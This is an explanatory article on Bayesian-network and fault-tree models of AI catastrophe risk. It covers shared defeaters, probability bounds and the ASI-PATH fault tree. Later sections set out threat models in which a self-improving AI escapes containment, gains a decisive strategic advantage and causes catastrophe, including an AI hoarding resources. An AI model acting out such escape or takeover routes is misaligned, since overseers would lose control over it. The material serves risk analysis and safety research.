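# Causal-network models of AI risk and the conditions their routes share

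## Networks, parent nodes and routes to catastrophe

A causal-network model of AI risk is a diagram of how artificial intelligence might cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. Its nodes represent uncertain conditions, such as whether anyone builds very capable AI, whether its developers can make it pursue the goals they intend, and whether rival developers avoid a race. Arrows run from these conditions through intermediate events to one or more disasters, and in many models each node has a probability. The method was used in other fields before it was applied to AI risk. The biologist Sewall Wright began the statistical study of causal diagrams in the 1920s, aerospace engineers were using tree-shaped diagrams to trace accidents back to their causes by the 1960s, and the nuclear industry turned to similar analyses after the Three Mile Island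 accident of 1979.

People who worry about AI usually have more than one disaster in mind. An AI system might seize power, people might gradually lose control as institutions hand over their decisions, or a small group might use AI to build a weapon. These routes may depend on the same few conditions. For example, if nobody ever builds advanced AI, every route that needs it is closed. A list doesn't show this dependence, so the routes can look like separate chances of disaster. Someone who gives each of five routes a 10 percent chance and treats them as independent gets a 41 percent chance that at least one occurs, and each added route raises the figure. A network shows how the routes depend on shared conditions, so readers can check that dependence and include it in their calculations.

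### Nodes, arrows and tables

A Bayesian network is a diagram of nodes connected by arrows, in which each node is an uncertain proposition. The arrows never form a loop, so following them from a node never leads back to it. An arrow from one node to another makes the first a parent of the second, and whoever builds the model must state how probable the second is for every combination of its parents' states. These probabilities make up the node's conditional probability table. A node without parents needs only one probability.

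A simple network has three nodes: advanced AI arrives this century, catastrophe occurs by route A, and catastrophe occurs by route B. Arrows lead from the first node to each of the other two. The numbers are invented for illustration, and the probability of arrival is set at 50%.

| | If advanced AI arrives (50%) | If it does not (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Route A runs | 60% | 0% |
| Route B runs | 60% | 0% |

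Each route has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent. If advanced AI arrives, both routes fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so at least one runs with probability 0.84. Advanced AI arrives with probability 0.5, so the overall chance that at least one route runs is 0.5 × 0.84, or 42 percent. Treating the two 30 percent routes as independent would give 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51 percent, which is more than the 50 percent chance that advanced AI arrives at all.

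Multiplying 0.4 by 0.4 was valid only because every Bayesian network assumes the Markov condition. This says that, given the states of its parents, a node is independent of every other node except its descendants. The probability of any combination of states for all the nodes is then the product of one table entry per node. The probability of arrival with route A running and route B not running is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 12 percent. The condition also reduces the number of probabilities needed for twenty yes-or-no propositions from more than a million to at most 160, provided no node has more than three parents.

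The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes two ways this assumption can fail that matter for AI risk. One is a missing common cause. If both routes also depend on how hard it is to make AI safe, and the diagram leaves that out, the routes remain correlated even given arrival, and the 84 percent figure is wrong. The other is a node that is too coarse. "Arrives this century" covers both 2030 and 2090, and if an early date makes both routes likelier, then learning that one route occurred makes an early date more likely, and therefore the other route too.

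### Chains, common causes and common effects

Larger networks combine three small patterns. The most important one here is the common cause, which the example already contains, since the arrival of advanced AI is a cause of both routes. If an observer learns that route A has run, they can infer that advanced AI has arrived, so their probability for route B rises from 30 to 60 percent, even though neither route affects the other. If they already knew about the arrival, learning that route A has run would leave their probability for route B at 60 percent.

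In a chain, each event leads to the next, so the chain stops if any link fails. For example, advanced AI arrives, governments put it in charge of critical systems, and they then lose control of those systems. If these are the only arrows, an observer who knows that governments have handed over the systems learns nothing more about the danger from knowing that advanced AI has arrived, because its arrival affects the danger only through the handover.

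Knowing that a common effect has occurred, by contrast, can make independent causes correlated. The example can be extended with a fourth node, "catastrophe", which has arrows from both routes and occurs whenever either route runs. If arrival is certain, each route has a 60 percent probability of running, independently of the other. If a catastrophe then occurs, the probability that route A ran rises to about 71 percent, because at least one route must have run. If investigators then find that route B ran, the probability for route A falls back to 60 percent, because route B already accounts for the catastrophe.

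### Fault trees and influence diagrams

A fault tree starts from one bad outcome, called the top event. The analyst asks what could immediately cause it, then repeats the question for each answer until the causes are basic enough to estimate. Logic gates connect the levels. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a manual for NASA, illustrates the OR gate with a valve stuck closed, for which hardware failure, human error or a test in progress would each be enough. Its example of an AND gate is a power line that goes dead only if two fuel cells and a battery all fail. The output of a NOT gate holds when its input does not. In models of AI catastrophe, an OR gate typically joins the routes, and AND gates join the conditions that a single route needs.

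The AND, OR and NOT gates in a fault tree are deterministic, so the basic events determine whether the top event occurs. Analysts assign probabilities only to the basic events. A Bayesian network is more general because its conditional probability tables can contain any probability, such as 60 percent, whereas each of these gates is equivalent to a table containing only zeros and ones. Fault-tree analysts can get around this restriction with a variant of the INHIBIT gate, in which an event is necessary for the output but produces it only some of the time.

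Shared conditions are an old problem in fault-tree analysis. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe two pumps, either of which could do the job alone, but both draw on a single tank, so losing the tank would disable both. They also warn about dependencies that a fault tree does not show, such as a design flaw common to several components or check valves installed backwards, and they say that leaving these out can seriously understate the probability of the top event.

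Treating routes to catastrophe as independent when they share a parent overstates the chance that at least one occurs, whereas the same assumption understates the chance that all backup systems fail. Backup systems sit under an AND gate because all of them must fail, while alternative routes sit under an OR gate because one is enough. In the three-node example, assuming independence gives a 9 percent chance that both routes occur, when the true figure is 18 percent, and a 51 percent chance that at least one occurs, when the true figure is 42 percent. A shared parent makes bad outcomes more likely to occur together, which makes backups less reliable but lowers the chance that anything goes wrong.

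Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, prefer Bayesian networks to fault trees for AI partly because AI changes quickly. They argue that a fault tree's structure is static, whereas a new observation at one node of a Bayesian network updates the probabilities throughout. They acknowledge that networks in practice often reduce each node to success or failure and so lose partial successes, that somebody has to keep both the structure and the numbers up to date, and that there is no objective dataset against which to check a network about intolerable AI risks. A network's flexibility does not make its probabilities any better founded.

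An influence diagram can represent choices, which neither kind of diagram does in its plain form. It is a Bayesian network with decision nodes, whose values somebody picks, and often a node for how good or bad the outcome is. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) combines an influence diagram with a fault tree. The tree shows how an AI far more intelligent than humans could cause a catastrophe, and decision nodes at the side represent measures such as boards that review risky research. Once the probabilities are filled in, a planner could compare the chance of catastrophe with and without a given measure.

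### Observing a node and setting it

Such a comparison needs more than correct probabilities, because learning that a node has some value differs from setting it to that value. The standard illustration in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a woman called Cheryl, who has an unnoticed potassium deficiency on 20 percent of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 90 percent and gets a migraine with probability 90 percent; on other days both figures are 10 percent. A colleague who sees Cheryl eat a banana should expect a migraine with a probability of about 65 percent, and one who sees her go without should expect one with a probability of about 12 percent. But if Cheryl resolved either to eat bananas or to give them up, her chance of a migraine would be 26 percent in both cases, because eating bananas is a symptom of the deficiency and does not cause migraines.

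Intervening on a node in the diagram means deleting the arrows that point into it, fixing its value, and leaving every other node's table unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(X = x) to distinguish it from observing that X = x.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Suppose that hard safety problems make laboratories more likely to pause their work and also make a catastrophe more likely. An outsider who sees a laboratory pause then has reason to worry more. But a regulator who orders a pause learns nothing from doing so about how hard the problems are, and the order reduces the danger only as much as the pause itself helps.

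A Bayesian network can have all its probabilities right and still mislead the regulator, because its arrows need not stand for causes. *Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal* describes building a network by taking the variables in some order and giving each one, as its parents, the smallest set of earlier variables that makes the remaining earlier ones irrelevant to it. In the essay's worked example, the resulting network looks plainly wrong as an account of what causes what. Data on the probabilities cannot always show which causal structure is right. A common effect produces a distinctive pattern of correlations, but a chain and a common cause produce the same one, so telling them apart requires further information, such as which event comes first.

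Reversing one arrow in the three-node example, so that it runs from route A to arrival, need not change any probability in the model. Route A keeps its 30 percent probability, and arrival is certain if route A runs and about 29 percent likely if it does not. As a causal model, however, the redrawn diagram implies that blocking route A would cut the chance that advanced AI arrives from 50 to 29 percent, which is absurd.

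These models can therefore be used to put an upper limit on risk with probabilities alone. If there is a 50 percent chance that advanced AI never arrives, and every route to catastrophe requires it, the total probability of catastrophe by these routes cannot exceed 50 percent. Arguing that a ban on building advanced AI would prevent the disasters also requires interpreting the arrows as causes and defending that interpretation.

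### Shared nodes and defeaters

Three conditions recur upstream of the routes. Timelines are about when, if ever, advanced AI arrives, and so how long people have to prepare. Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to get an advanced AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Coordination is whether companies and governments can agree on precautions and keep to them when they could gain an advantage by racing ahead. A condition is a shared node if it affects two or more routes, or two or more steps of one route, directly or through other nodes.

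A shared defeater is a state of a shared node in which none of the model's routes can run. In the example, the shared defeater is that advanced AI does not arrive, as the right-hand column of zeros shows. Fault-tree analysts use a similar concept called a path set, which is a set of events whose joint absence guarantees that the top event does not occur. A path set can have a single member. In the power-line case, a working battery is enough to prevent the top event, whatever happens to the fuel cells. In Barrett and Baum's tree, catastrophe requires six conditions together, so each condition is a single-member path set.

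A partial defeater is a state of a shared node that blocks some routes and leaves others open. Barrett and Baum consider enhancing human abilities, for instance by connecting brains to computers. Enhanced humans might keep pace with AI that improved slowly and stop any unsafe system from gaining an advantage over them. But they would be too slow if AI improved very fast, so even perfect enhancement would block only the routes in which AI improves slowly.

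Whether a state defeats every route or only some depends on which routes the modeller has drawn and how strictly the node is defined. The non-arrival of advanced AI blocks every route that needs advanced AI. If the modeller adds a route in which criminals attack a power grid using today's weaker systems, the same state becomes a partial defeater, even though no one's forecast for advanced AI has changed. A zero in the table must also mean that the state rules the route out. Easy alignment might make an AI takeover far less likely, but a careless developer could still skip the precautions, and a route left at 5 percent should not be entered as zero.

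## How a shared parent node limits the total probability

In the three-node example, the total (the probability that at least one route leads to catastrophe) could not pass 50 percent, the chance that advanced AI arrives. Any shared defeater sets a limit of this kind. Call the defeater D and its probability q. A catastrophe happens either while D holds or while it does not, so

total = q × P(catastrophe if D holds) + (1 − q) × P(catastrophe if D does not hold)

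No route can run while D holds, so the whole of the q term is zero. The probability of catastrophe when D does not hold may be very hard to estimate, but it cannot be more than 1. Setting it to 1 gives the upper bound:

total ≤ 1 − q

The number of routes does not appear in this inequality, so adding more routes does not change the upper bound as long as D blocks them too.

The derivation doesn't require the routes to be independent or the Markov condition to hold. It also doesn't require the arrows to represent causes, because reversing an arrow without changing any probability leaves both q and the zero unchanged.

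*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) contains a small model of this kind. Transformative AI arrives with probability p1 and, if it arrives, takes over from humans with probability p2. A takeover by a well-aligned AI that accepts correction ends well. Otherwise one of two paths leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the formula for the total is

p(doom) = p1·p2·p3 + p1·p2·(1 − p3)·p4

Here p3 is the chance that a takeover ends in disaster by one path, and p4 is the chance that it does so by the other path if it has not already done so. Both terms contain p1·p2, so the total equals p1·p2 multiplied by p3 + (1 − p3)·p4. That second factor is never more than 1, so the total cannot exceed p1·p2. With hypothetical probabilities of 80 percent for arrival and 50 percent for takeover, the total could be at most 40 percent for any values of p3 and p4.

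### Catastrophe despite the defeater

Few defeaters are perfect. The leak, e, is the probability that catastrophe occurs even though the supposed defeater holds. With a leak, the q term no longer disappears, and the upper bound becomes

total ≤ (1 − q) + q × e

A defeater with a probability of 60 percent and a leak of 5 percent gives an upper bound of 43 percent instead of 40.

Builders of Bayesian networks use the word "leak" in a slightly different sense. In *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* (2013), a leak probability is the chance that an effect occurs when every cause in the model is absent. Henrion (2013) argues in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* that a network is never complete, so its builder should estimate a base rate for the causes it leaves out. His network for diagnosing root disorders in apple trees included late pruning, late fertilizing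 and a warm autumn as causes of late-season growth. The plant pathologist who supplied the probabilities estimated a 10 percent chance of such growth when all three were absent.

In a model of AI risk, a leak can come from a route in the diagram that the modeller wrongly thought was closed, as when a careless developer causes a disaster even though alignment is easy. It can also come from a route missing from the diagram. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) handles a similar remainder by splitting the probability of an existential outcome into one part for outcomes that involve a specified civilization-scale catastrophe and another for outcomes that do not, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power. An analyst may drop the second part only by explicitly assuming that its probability is zero. Giving 1 − q as the upper bound likewise assumes that the leak has zero probability.

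The formula also covers partial defeaters, for which e is the probability that the routes left open lead to catastrophe while the state holds. Suppose advanced AI has a 60 percent chance of never arriving, and that if it never arrives, criminals using weaker systems still have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by attacking a power grid. The upper bound is then 40 percent plus 0.6 × 20 percent, or 52 percent.

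### Five, ten and twenty routes

Suppose a forecaster lists five routes and gives each a probability of 20 percent. If the routes are independent, the probability that none occurs is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so the total probability that at least one occurs is 67.2 percent. Now suppose that all five routes require the same condition, which has a probability of 40 percent, and that when it holds, each route has an independent 50 percent chance of occurring. Each route still has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent, so the forecaster's list is unchanged. But no route can occur without the condition, and when it holds, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent. The total probability is therefore 0.4 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or 38.75 percent.

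The total can exceed the shared condition's probability if the routes have a leak, meaning a small chance of running without the condition. If each of the five routes has an independent 2 percent chance of doing so, the probability that at least one runs without the condition is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 percent. The condition is absent 60 percent of the time, so the leak adds almost 6 percentage points to the total.

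| Number of routes | Independent, 20% each | Shared condition, no leak | Shared condition, 2% leak per route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67.2% | 38.75% | 44.5% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 39.96% | 50.9% |
| 20 | 98.8% | just under 40% | 59.9% |

Going from five routes to ten adds 22 percentage points to the total if the routes are independent, but little more than one point if they share the condition without a leak. In the right-hand column, the total keeps rising because each new route adds its own leak. In the formula, e is the combined leak for all the routes, and it grows from 9.6 percent with five routes to 33 percent with twenty. With enough routes, e would approach 100 percent and the upper bound would no longer limit the total.

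Henrion warns that entering 0 or 1 in a network can have drastically different effects from entering 0.01 or 0.99. In this example, a 2 percent leak changes the total by about one point for a single route, but by 20 points for twenty routes. The 20-point figure assumes the leaks are independent. They could instead all come from one mistake, such as misjudging which AI systems are dangerous, in which case the combined leak would be 2 percent and the five-route total would be 39.95 percent.

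Sharing a condition lowers the total probability because it makes the routes more likely to occur together. Five routes at 20 percent each average one route per possible future, whether or not they share a condition. If they are independent, about 67 futures in a hundred contain at least one route, and those futures average about 1.5 routes. With the shared condition and no leak, only 39 futures in a hundred contain any, but those average 2.6. The chance that all five routes occur rises from 0.03 percent to 1.25 percent.

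### When sharing lowers the total

This pattern holds generally if the routes are independent once the state of the shared node is known, and if a state that makes one route more likely never makes another less likely. Sharing the node then lowers the chance that at least one route runs and raises the chance that all run together, compared with independent routes that have the same individual probabilities.

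The result follows from an inequality named after the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev. Jakubowski (2020), in *A complement to the Chebyshev integral inequality*, states it for two functions f and g that never decrease as a random variable X increases. Writing E for the average, it is

E[f(X)·g(X)] ≥ E[f(X)]·E[g(X)]

Let X be the state of the shared node, ordered from safest to most dangerous, and let f and g be the probabilities of routes A and B in each state. The left-hand side is then the probability that both routes run, and the right-hand side is what that probability would be if the routes were independent.

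The proof compares two futures drawn independently, with the shared node in state X in one and state Y in the other. If route A is more likely in one of these futures, route B is at least as likely there as in the other. The product (f(X) − f(Y))·(g(X) − g(Y)) is therefore never negative, and neither is its average, which is twice the difference between the two sides of the inequality. Jakubowski also proves that the two sides are equal only if f or g is constant, leaving aside events of probability zero. In a risk model, sharing the node therefore makes no difference only when one of the two routes does not depend on it.

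The result for "at least one" follows from applying the inequality to the chances that each route fails. Both chances decrease as the node becomes more dangerous, so they also move together, and the chance that both routes fail is at least as high as under independence. The chance that at least one route runs is therefore no higher than under independence.

The argument also works for more than two routes. Because probabilities are never negative, the product of two probabilities that rise with danger also rises with danger, so a modeller can add the remaining routes one at a time. *An inequality for correlated measurable functions* (Zucca, 2007) and *Correlation Inequality for Formal Series* (2013) both prove versions for any number of functions.

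The states do not need a natural order from safe to dangerous. *Robust interpolation inequalities via Chebyshev-type integral inequalities* (2026) points out that two functions can rise and fall together even if neither is monotonic. For example, two routes might both be most likely if advanced AI arrives very early or very late, and least likely if it arrives in between. Their shared dependence on the arrival date would still lower the total probability.

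Most models of AI risk have several shared parents. Harris's inequality (1960) extends the result to any number of independent parents, as long as each parent changes the probability of all the routes it affects in the same direction. For example, early arrival and hard alignment could both be parents of every route, provided that neither makes any route less likely. The FKG inequality (Fortuin, Kasteleyn and Ginibre, 1971) also allows some kinds of correlation between the parents, roughly those in which dangerous states tend to occur together.

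If two routes respond to a shared node in opposite directions, the inequality reverses, and sharing the node raises the total probability. *When Is the Gini Loading More Prudent?* (2026) states both this version and the usual one. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that one AI project gets far ahead of its rivals and a 50 percent chance that several stay level. A project that is far ahead has a 40 percent chance of seizing power, which it could not do against equals. If several projects stay level, there is a 40 percent chance that they start a catastrophic war, which would not happen if one dominated. Each route has an overall probability of 20 percent, and they can never both occur, so the total is 40 percent, compared with 36 percent if they were independent. Each state of this node is a partial defeater, but neither blocks both routes. Sharing also raises the total in Pilditch's published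 Bayesian network of misaligned AI (2022).

A model with a shared defeater can still give a higher total than it would if the paths were independent. In the formula from *The Economics of p(doom)*, if p1·p2 is 40 percent and p3 and p4 are each 50 percent, one path has a probability of 20 percent and the other 10 percent. The paths exclude each other, so the total is 30 percent, whereas two independent paths with those probabilities would give 28 percent. The upper bound of 40 percent still applies, because it doesn't depend on how the paths are related.

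### Limits when the dependence is unknown

When a forecaster has a probability for each route but doesn't know how the routes are related, the Fréchet inequalities give the widest possible range for the combined probabilities. The chance that at least one route runs is at least the probability of the most likely route and at most the sum of all the probabilities, or 1 if the sum is larger. The chance that all the routes run is at most the probability of the least likely route and at least the sum of the probabilities minus (n − 1), where n is the number of routes, or 0 if that is negative.

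For five routes at 20 percent each, the total probability could be anything from 20 percent, if the routes always occur together, to 100 percent, if every future contains exactly one of them. Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, derives the corresponding limits for "at least k of n events" and constructs the patterns of dependence that reach them. For instance, the chance that at least two of the five routes occur is at most 50 percent, because there is an average of one route per future and so no more than half the futures can contain two.

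Knowing about a shared condition narrows this range greatly, even if nothing else is known about how the routes depend on one another. Suppose again that all five routes need the same condition, which has a probability of 40 percent, and that each route has a 50 percent chance of running when it holds. The chance that at least one route runs is then between 50 and 100 percent if the condition holds. Multiplying by 0.4 gives a total probability between 20 and 40 percent, compared with 20 to 100 percent without knowing about the condition. The earlier figure of 38.75 percent is near the top of the narrower range because it is based on the assumption that the five routes are independent once the condition holds.

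The limits on the probability that several events all happen matter most for safeguards. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time, where disaster requires all ten to fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 10 percent, the Fréchet upper limit. That is ten times the risk of relying on a single technique that fails 1 percent of the time. Dung and Mai then compare seven real alignment techniques against seven ways of failing, such as developers being unwilling to make the sacrifices that safety requires. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, although they find notable differences. Their comparison does not measure how strongly the failures are correlated, but it is a good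 reason not to use the one-in-ten-billion figure.

### Combining several defeaters

A model may have more than one shared defeater, such as advanced AI never arriving, alignment turning out to be easy, or developers coordinating well enough to avoid every disaster. Suppose that each of these would block every route and has a probability of 30 percent. The probability of catastrophe can then be no higher than the probability that none of them holds.

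If the defeaters are independent, the probability that none of them holds is 0.7³, or 34.3 percent. If they always hold together, it is 70 percent, as if there were only one. If they never overlap, at least one of them holds 90 percent of the time, and the upper bound falls to 10 percent. The figures of 10 and 70 percent are the Fréchet limits again, with defeaters in place of routes. Someone who does not know how the three are related can claim only the 70 percent bound, because an additional defeater lowers the bound only if it sometimes holds when the others do not.

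Defeaters can also share a parent. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be slow or fast, and each defeater has a 50 percent chance of holding if progress is slow and a 10 percent chance if it is fast. Each still has an overall probability of 30 percent. If they are independent given the speed of progress, all three fail with probability 0.5 × 0.5³ + 0.5 × 0.9³, or 42.7 percent. The shared parent raises the upper bound by more than 8 points because it makes the defeaters more likely to fail together. Uncertainty about the probabilities adds a further complication when the estimates tend to be high or low together, which matters in the MTAIR team's model of Carlsmith's argument (2023).

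In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) build their whole analysis from four defeaters. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful systems do emerge, their goals might keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system with the goal of doing so. AI could destroy humanity by going rogue or through misuse by terrorists, and Cappelen and colleagues define the scientific barrier strongly enough to rule out both. This makes it a shared defeater rather than a partial one. Alignment and oversight also leave no remaining risk when they succeed, because both count as successful only if powerful AI does not destroy humanity. Any doubt about whether good alignment would be enough must therefore be included in the probability that alignment succeeds.

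To allow for dependence, Cappelen and colleagues estimate each defeater's chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed, then multiply these chances. If each of four defeaters has a 50 percent chance of success when the earlier ones have failed, the chance that humanity is destroyed is 6.25 percent. That total rises to about 66 percent if each has a 10 percent chance of success and falls to 0.01 percent if each has a 90 percent chance, so moderate disagreements about each step lead to very large disagreements about the total.

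The calculation is correct only if whoever supplies the numbers takes the supposition seriously. Cappelen and colleagues say that the obstacles to alignment and oversight overlap, since AI systems in strategic conflict with humanity would be harder both to align and to control. Learning that alignment has failed should therefore lower our confidence in oversight. Someone who gives each of four defeaters a 50 percent chance without considering the others might multiply the numbers and get 6.25 percent, but if the four always succeed or fail together, the right answer is 50 percent.

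### Why an upper bound is not an estimate

The upper bound of 1 − q equals the total only if catastrophe is certain whenever the defeater fails. Cappelen and colleagues make that assumption for their four defeaters combined, so they can treat their product, 6.25 percent, as the probability of destruction. They also mention relaxing the assumption to allow for other ways to survive. If those had a 50 percent chance of working after all four defeaters failed, the probability of destruction would fall to about 3 percent.

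Without such an assumption, the total can be far below the upper bound. In the five-route example, if each route had a 1 percent chance of running once the condition holds, instead of 50 percent, the upper bound would still be 40 percent but the total would be about 2 percent. With the original 50 percent chances, the total would be 20 percent if all five routes depended on the same further event and so always ran together.

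Adding routes can bring the total so close to the upper bound that the bound looks like an estimate. In the ten-route example, the total is within 0.05 percentage points of the bound only because the modeller gave each route even odds and treated the routes as independent once the condition held. If five of the routes were variants of the other five, they should have added little or nothing to the total. A total close to the bound is weak evidence that the danger is that high, because it may reflect how finely the modeller divided the routes.

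The value of q also matters more when the total is close to the bound. Henrion shows that when a parent's probability changes, its child's probability changes by that amount times the difference the parent makes. With five routes at even odds and no leak, the shared condition makes a difference of about 97 points, so a 10-point error in its probability changes the total by 9.7 points. With the 1 percent routes, the same error changes the total by about half a point. The error in the total is never larger than the error at the shared node, but with many likely routes it is almost as large.

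The same arithmetic can also test whether a low estimate is reasonable. Cappelen and colleagues consider someone who gives at most an 80 percent chance that scientific barriers or a ban will stop extremely powerful AI, which leaves at least a 20 percent chance that it will emerge. To keep the total probability below 5 percent, this person must believe that alignment or oversight would then have at least a 75 percent chance of success.

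## The ASI-PATH fault tree (2016)

Barrett and Baum's Artificial Superintelligence Pathways Model (ASI-PATH) is a fault tree in which six conditions must all hold for a catastrophe to occur. An artificial superintelligence is an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. Barrett and Baum drew the tree ten years before Cappelen and colleagues multiplied the chances of four defeaters failing.

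The tree covers one kind of scenario, in which people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software. Each version creates a more intelligent one until one or more superintelligences emerge, a process Barrett and Baum call takeoff. These superintelligences gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), a lead large enough to dominate the world, and use it to cause a global catastrophe such as human extinction.

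### Six conditions joined by AND gates

The first three conditions give a superintelligence a DSA, and the other three lead it to use that advantage catastrophically.

| Condition | What would block it |
|---|---|
| Takeoff to superintelligence is possible | Self-improvement cannot go that far, or humans cannot build an AI that starts it |
| Someone builds a seed AI | No project succeeds, or the dangerous projects stop |
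| Containment fails | Some measure keeps the AI from gaining a DSA |
| Human attempts to make its goals safe fail | Its designers give it goals that do not lead to catastrophe |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | It comes to have safe goals without human help |
| Nothing deters it from acting unsafely | Another agent convinces it that causing a catastrophe is against its interests |

Because every route needs all six conditions, the failure of any one is a shared defeater. By the bound from the previous section, the total probability of catastrophe cannot exceed the probability of the least likely condition. If a forecaster gives the creation of a seed AI a 20 percent chance and each of the other five conditions a 90 percent chance, the total is at most 20 percent, however the conditions depend on one another. The six conditions together are also sufficient for catastrophe, so the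 total equals the probability that all of them hold, which is about 12 percent in this example if they are independent.

Barrett and Baum define containment as any measure that keeps the AI from gaining a DSA, and safe goals as goals that do not lead it to use a DSA to cause a catastrophe. As in Cappelen and colleagues' analysis, these definitions rule out a leak within the tree.

Researchers disagree about which of the conditions might be unlikely. Some doubt that humans could ever build an AI that improves itself to superintelligence. Others have suggested that sufficiently intelligent minds would become cooperative for game-theoretic reasons, which would prevent the fifth condition from being met. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro, however, argued that almost any simple goal could be dangerous. For example, an AI whose only goal was to play chess well might hoard the world's resources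 to play better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that nobody could deter a superintelligence that had a DSA. On that view, the sixth condition has a probability near 100 percent and barely limits the total probability.

### Branches below the six conditions

Lower in the tree, OR gates list alternative ways a condition can come about. For example, a seed AI could have roughly human-level general intelligence, either formed by a network of AIs or built another way. It could be good at AI research but worse than humans at most other things, or its design could be based partly on the human brain. It could also emulate a whole brain, which would require scanning the brain, translating the scan into a digital form and running the simulation. Barrett and Baum add one catch-all branch for other new designs and another for any remaining kind of seed AI.

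That makes seven ways to get a seed AI. The containment section has six forms of takeoff, three fast and three slow. It also has two ways for a superintelligence to end up uncontained: its developers might not try to contain it, or their measures might fail. This gives 7 × 6 × 2, or 84, combinations before counting the ways the superintelligence's goals could be unsafe. In fault-tree analysis, a minimal cut set is a set of events that is enough to cause the top event and includes no unnecessary events. Every minimal cut set in ASI-PATH includes some way of meeting each of the six conditions.

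This count requires an AND gate between takeoff and the failure to contain the resulting superintelligence. Barrett and Baum first join the two with "or", then restate the point with "and". Only "and" fits their scenario, in which an AI must both take off and escape control to gain a DSA.

A new branch under "someone builds a seed AI" can make that condition more likely, but it has no effect on the other five. Suppose a seed AI has a 50 percent chance of being built and containment has a 30 percent chance of failing. If new designs raise the first figure to 90 percent, the probability that all six conditions hold may rise, but it still cannot exceed 30 percent. A new branch can raise this upper limit only if it belongs to the least likely condition, and then only to the probability of the next least likely one. Even then, a forecaster who has already allowed for unknown designs in the catch-all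 branches need not raise the estimate when someone names one of them.

The section on human attempts to make the AI's goals safe has the most branches. It distinguishes proving mathematically that the goals are safe, training the AI during takeoff, and any other approach. Each could fail because nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the implementation has errors, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each failure could happen before or during takeoff, which gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 nodes at the bottom. All 30 feed into the same one of the six conditions, so they cannot push the total above a bound from any of the other five.

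Barrett and Baum did not know how some of the safety measures combine. An alternative diagram lists four kinds of measure that developers could build into a seed AI and connects them with a gate labelled "AND/OR?". The AI's goals become unsafe only if all four measures fail when any one is enough for safety, but after a single failure when safety needs all four. If each measure independently has a 50 percent chance of failing, the chance of unsafe goals is about 6 percent in the first case and 94 percent in the second. They suggest that a modeller could give each version of the gate a probability. Equal odds would average these two very different views of what safety requires, giving a 50 percent chance of unsafe goals.

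### Interventions that affect more than one condition

ASI-PATH has five decision nodes, each representing a measure people could take. Review boards could assess research projects and stop the dangerous ones, as the United States government reviews risky biomedical research. Funders could encourage safety research. The other three measures are enhancing human abilities, building restrictions into an AI (confinement) and using some AIs to keep others from gaining a DSA (enforcement).

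Review boards are the only measure with arrows to two of the six conditions. They could prevent a project from building a seed AI, and they could require projects that go ahead to have some containment. In the diagram, safety research affects only goal safety, and the remaining three measures affect only containment. Barrett and Baum say that the arrows are illustrative and that each measure could have other effects. For example, they note that an AI that tries to restrain another might interfere with its goals and make them unsafe.

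A shared measure makes the conditions dependent when people are unsure whether anyone will adopt it or how well it will work. Suppose review boards are equally likely to work well or badly. If they work well, there is a 30 percent chance that someone builds a seed AI and a 30 percent chance that containment fails; if they work badly, both figures are 70 percent. Each condition has an overall probability of 50 percent. The chance that both hold is 29 percent, rather than the 25 percent that independence would give, and its upper bound is still 50 percent.

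The date when someone builds a seed AI also affects more than one condition. Barrett and Baum cite suggestions that an earlier seed AI would have slower hardware and so take off more slowly, which would make it easier to contain. But its designers would have had less time to learn how to make its goals safe. Suppose early and late dates are equally likely, containment fails 30 percent of the time if the date is early and 70 percent if it is late, and goal safety fails 70 percent of the time if the date is early and 30 percent if it is late. Each failure then has an overall probability of 50 percent, but both occur only 21 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent if they were independent. A fast takeoff could instead make both failures more likely, because it would make containment harder and leave no time to train the AI's goals along the way.

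### Probabilities for two opposed views

Barrett and Baum gave the nodes no probabilities because many of the values were highly uncertain, and they judged that estimating them rigorously would take substantial research beyond the paper's scope. In a companion chapter, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process* (2017), they say that no empirical data would exist for large parts of such a tree, so analysts would have to rely on expert judgement, although experts' forecasts about AI had often been wrong. They propose asking superintelligence experts which developments matter and technological forecasters how long such developments usually take.

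Lohn (2026) writes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that there is still little empirical evidence for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe, so experts often rely on their best guesses. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the methods developed for nuclear power and aerospace assume analysts can identify most kinds of failure in advance, which is a poor assumption for AI systems used in open-ended settings. ASI-PATH has catch-all branches for unknown failures, but analysts still have to guess how likely those failures are.

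In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) made a first attempt to assign probabilities to the six conditions. They compared Bostrom's views on three of them with those of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and set the other three to 100 percent.

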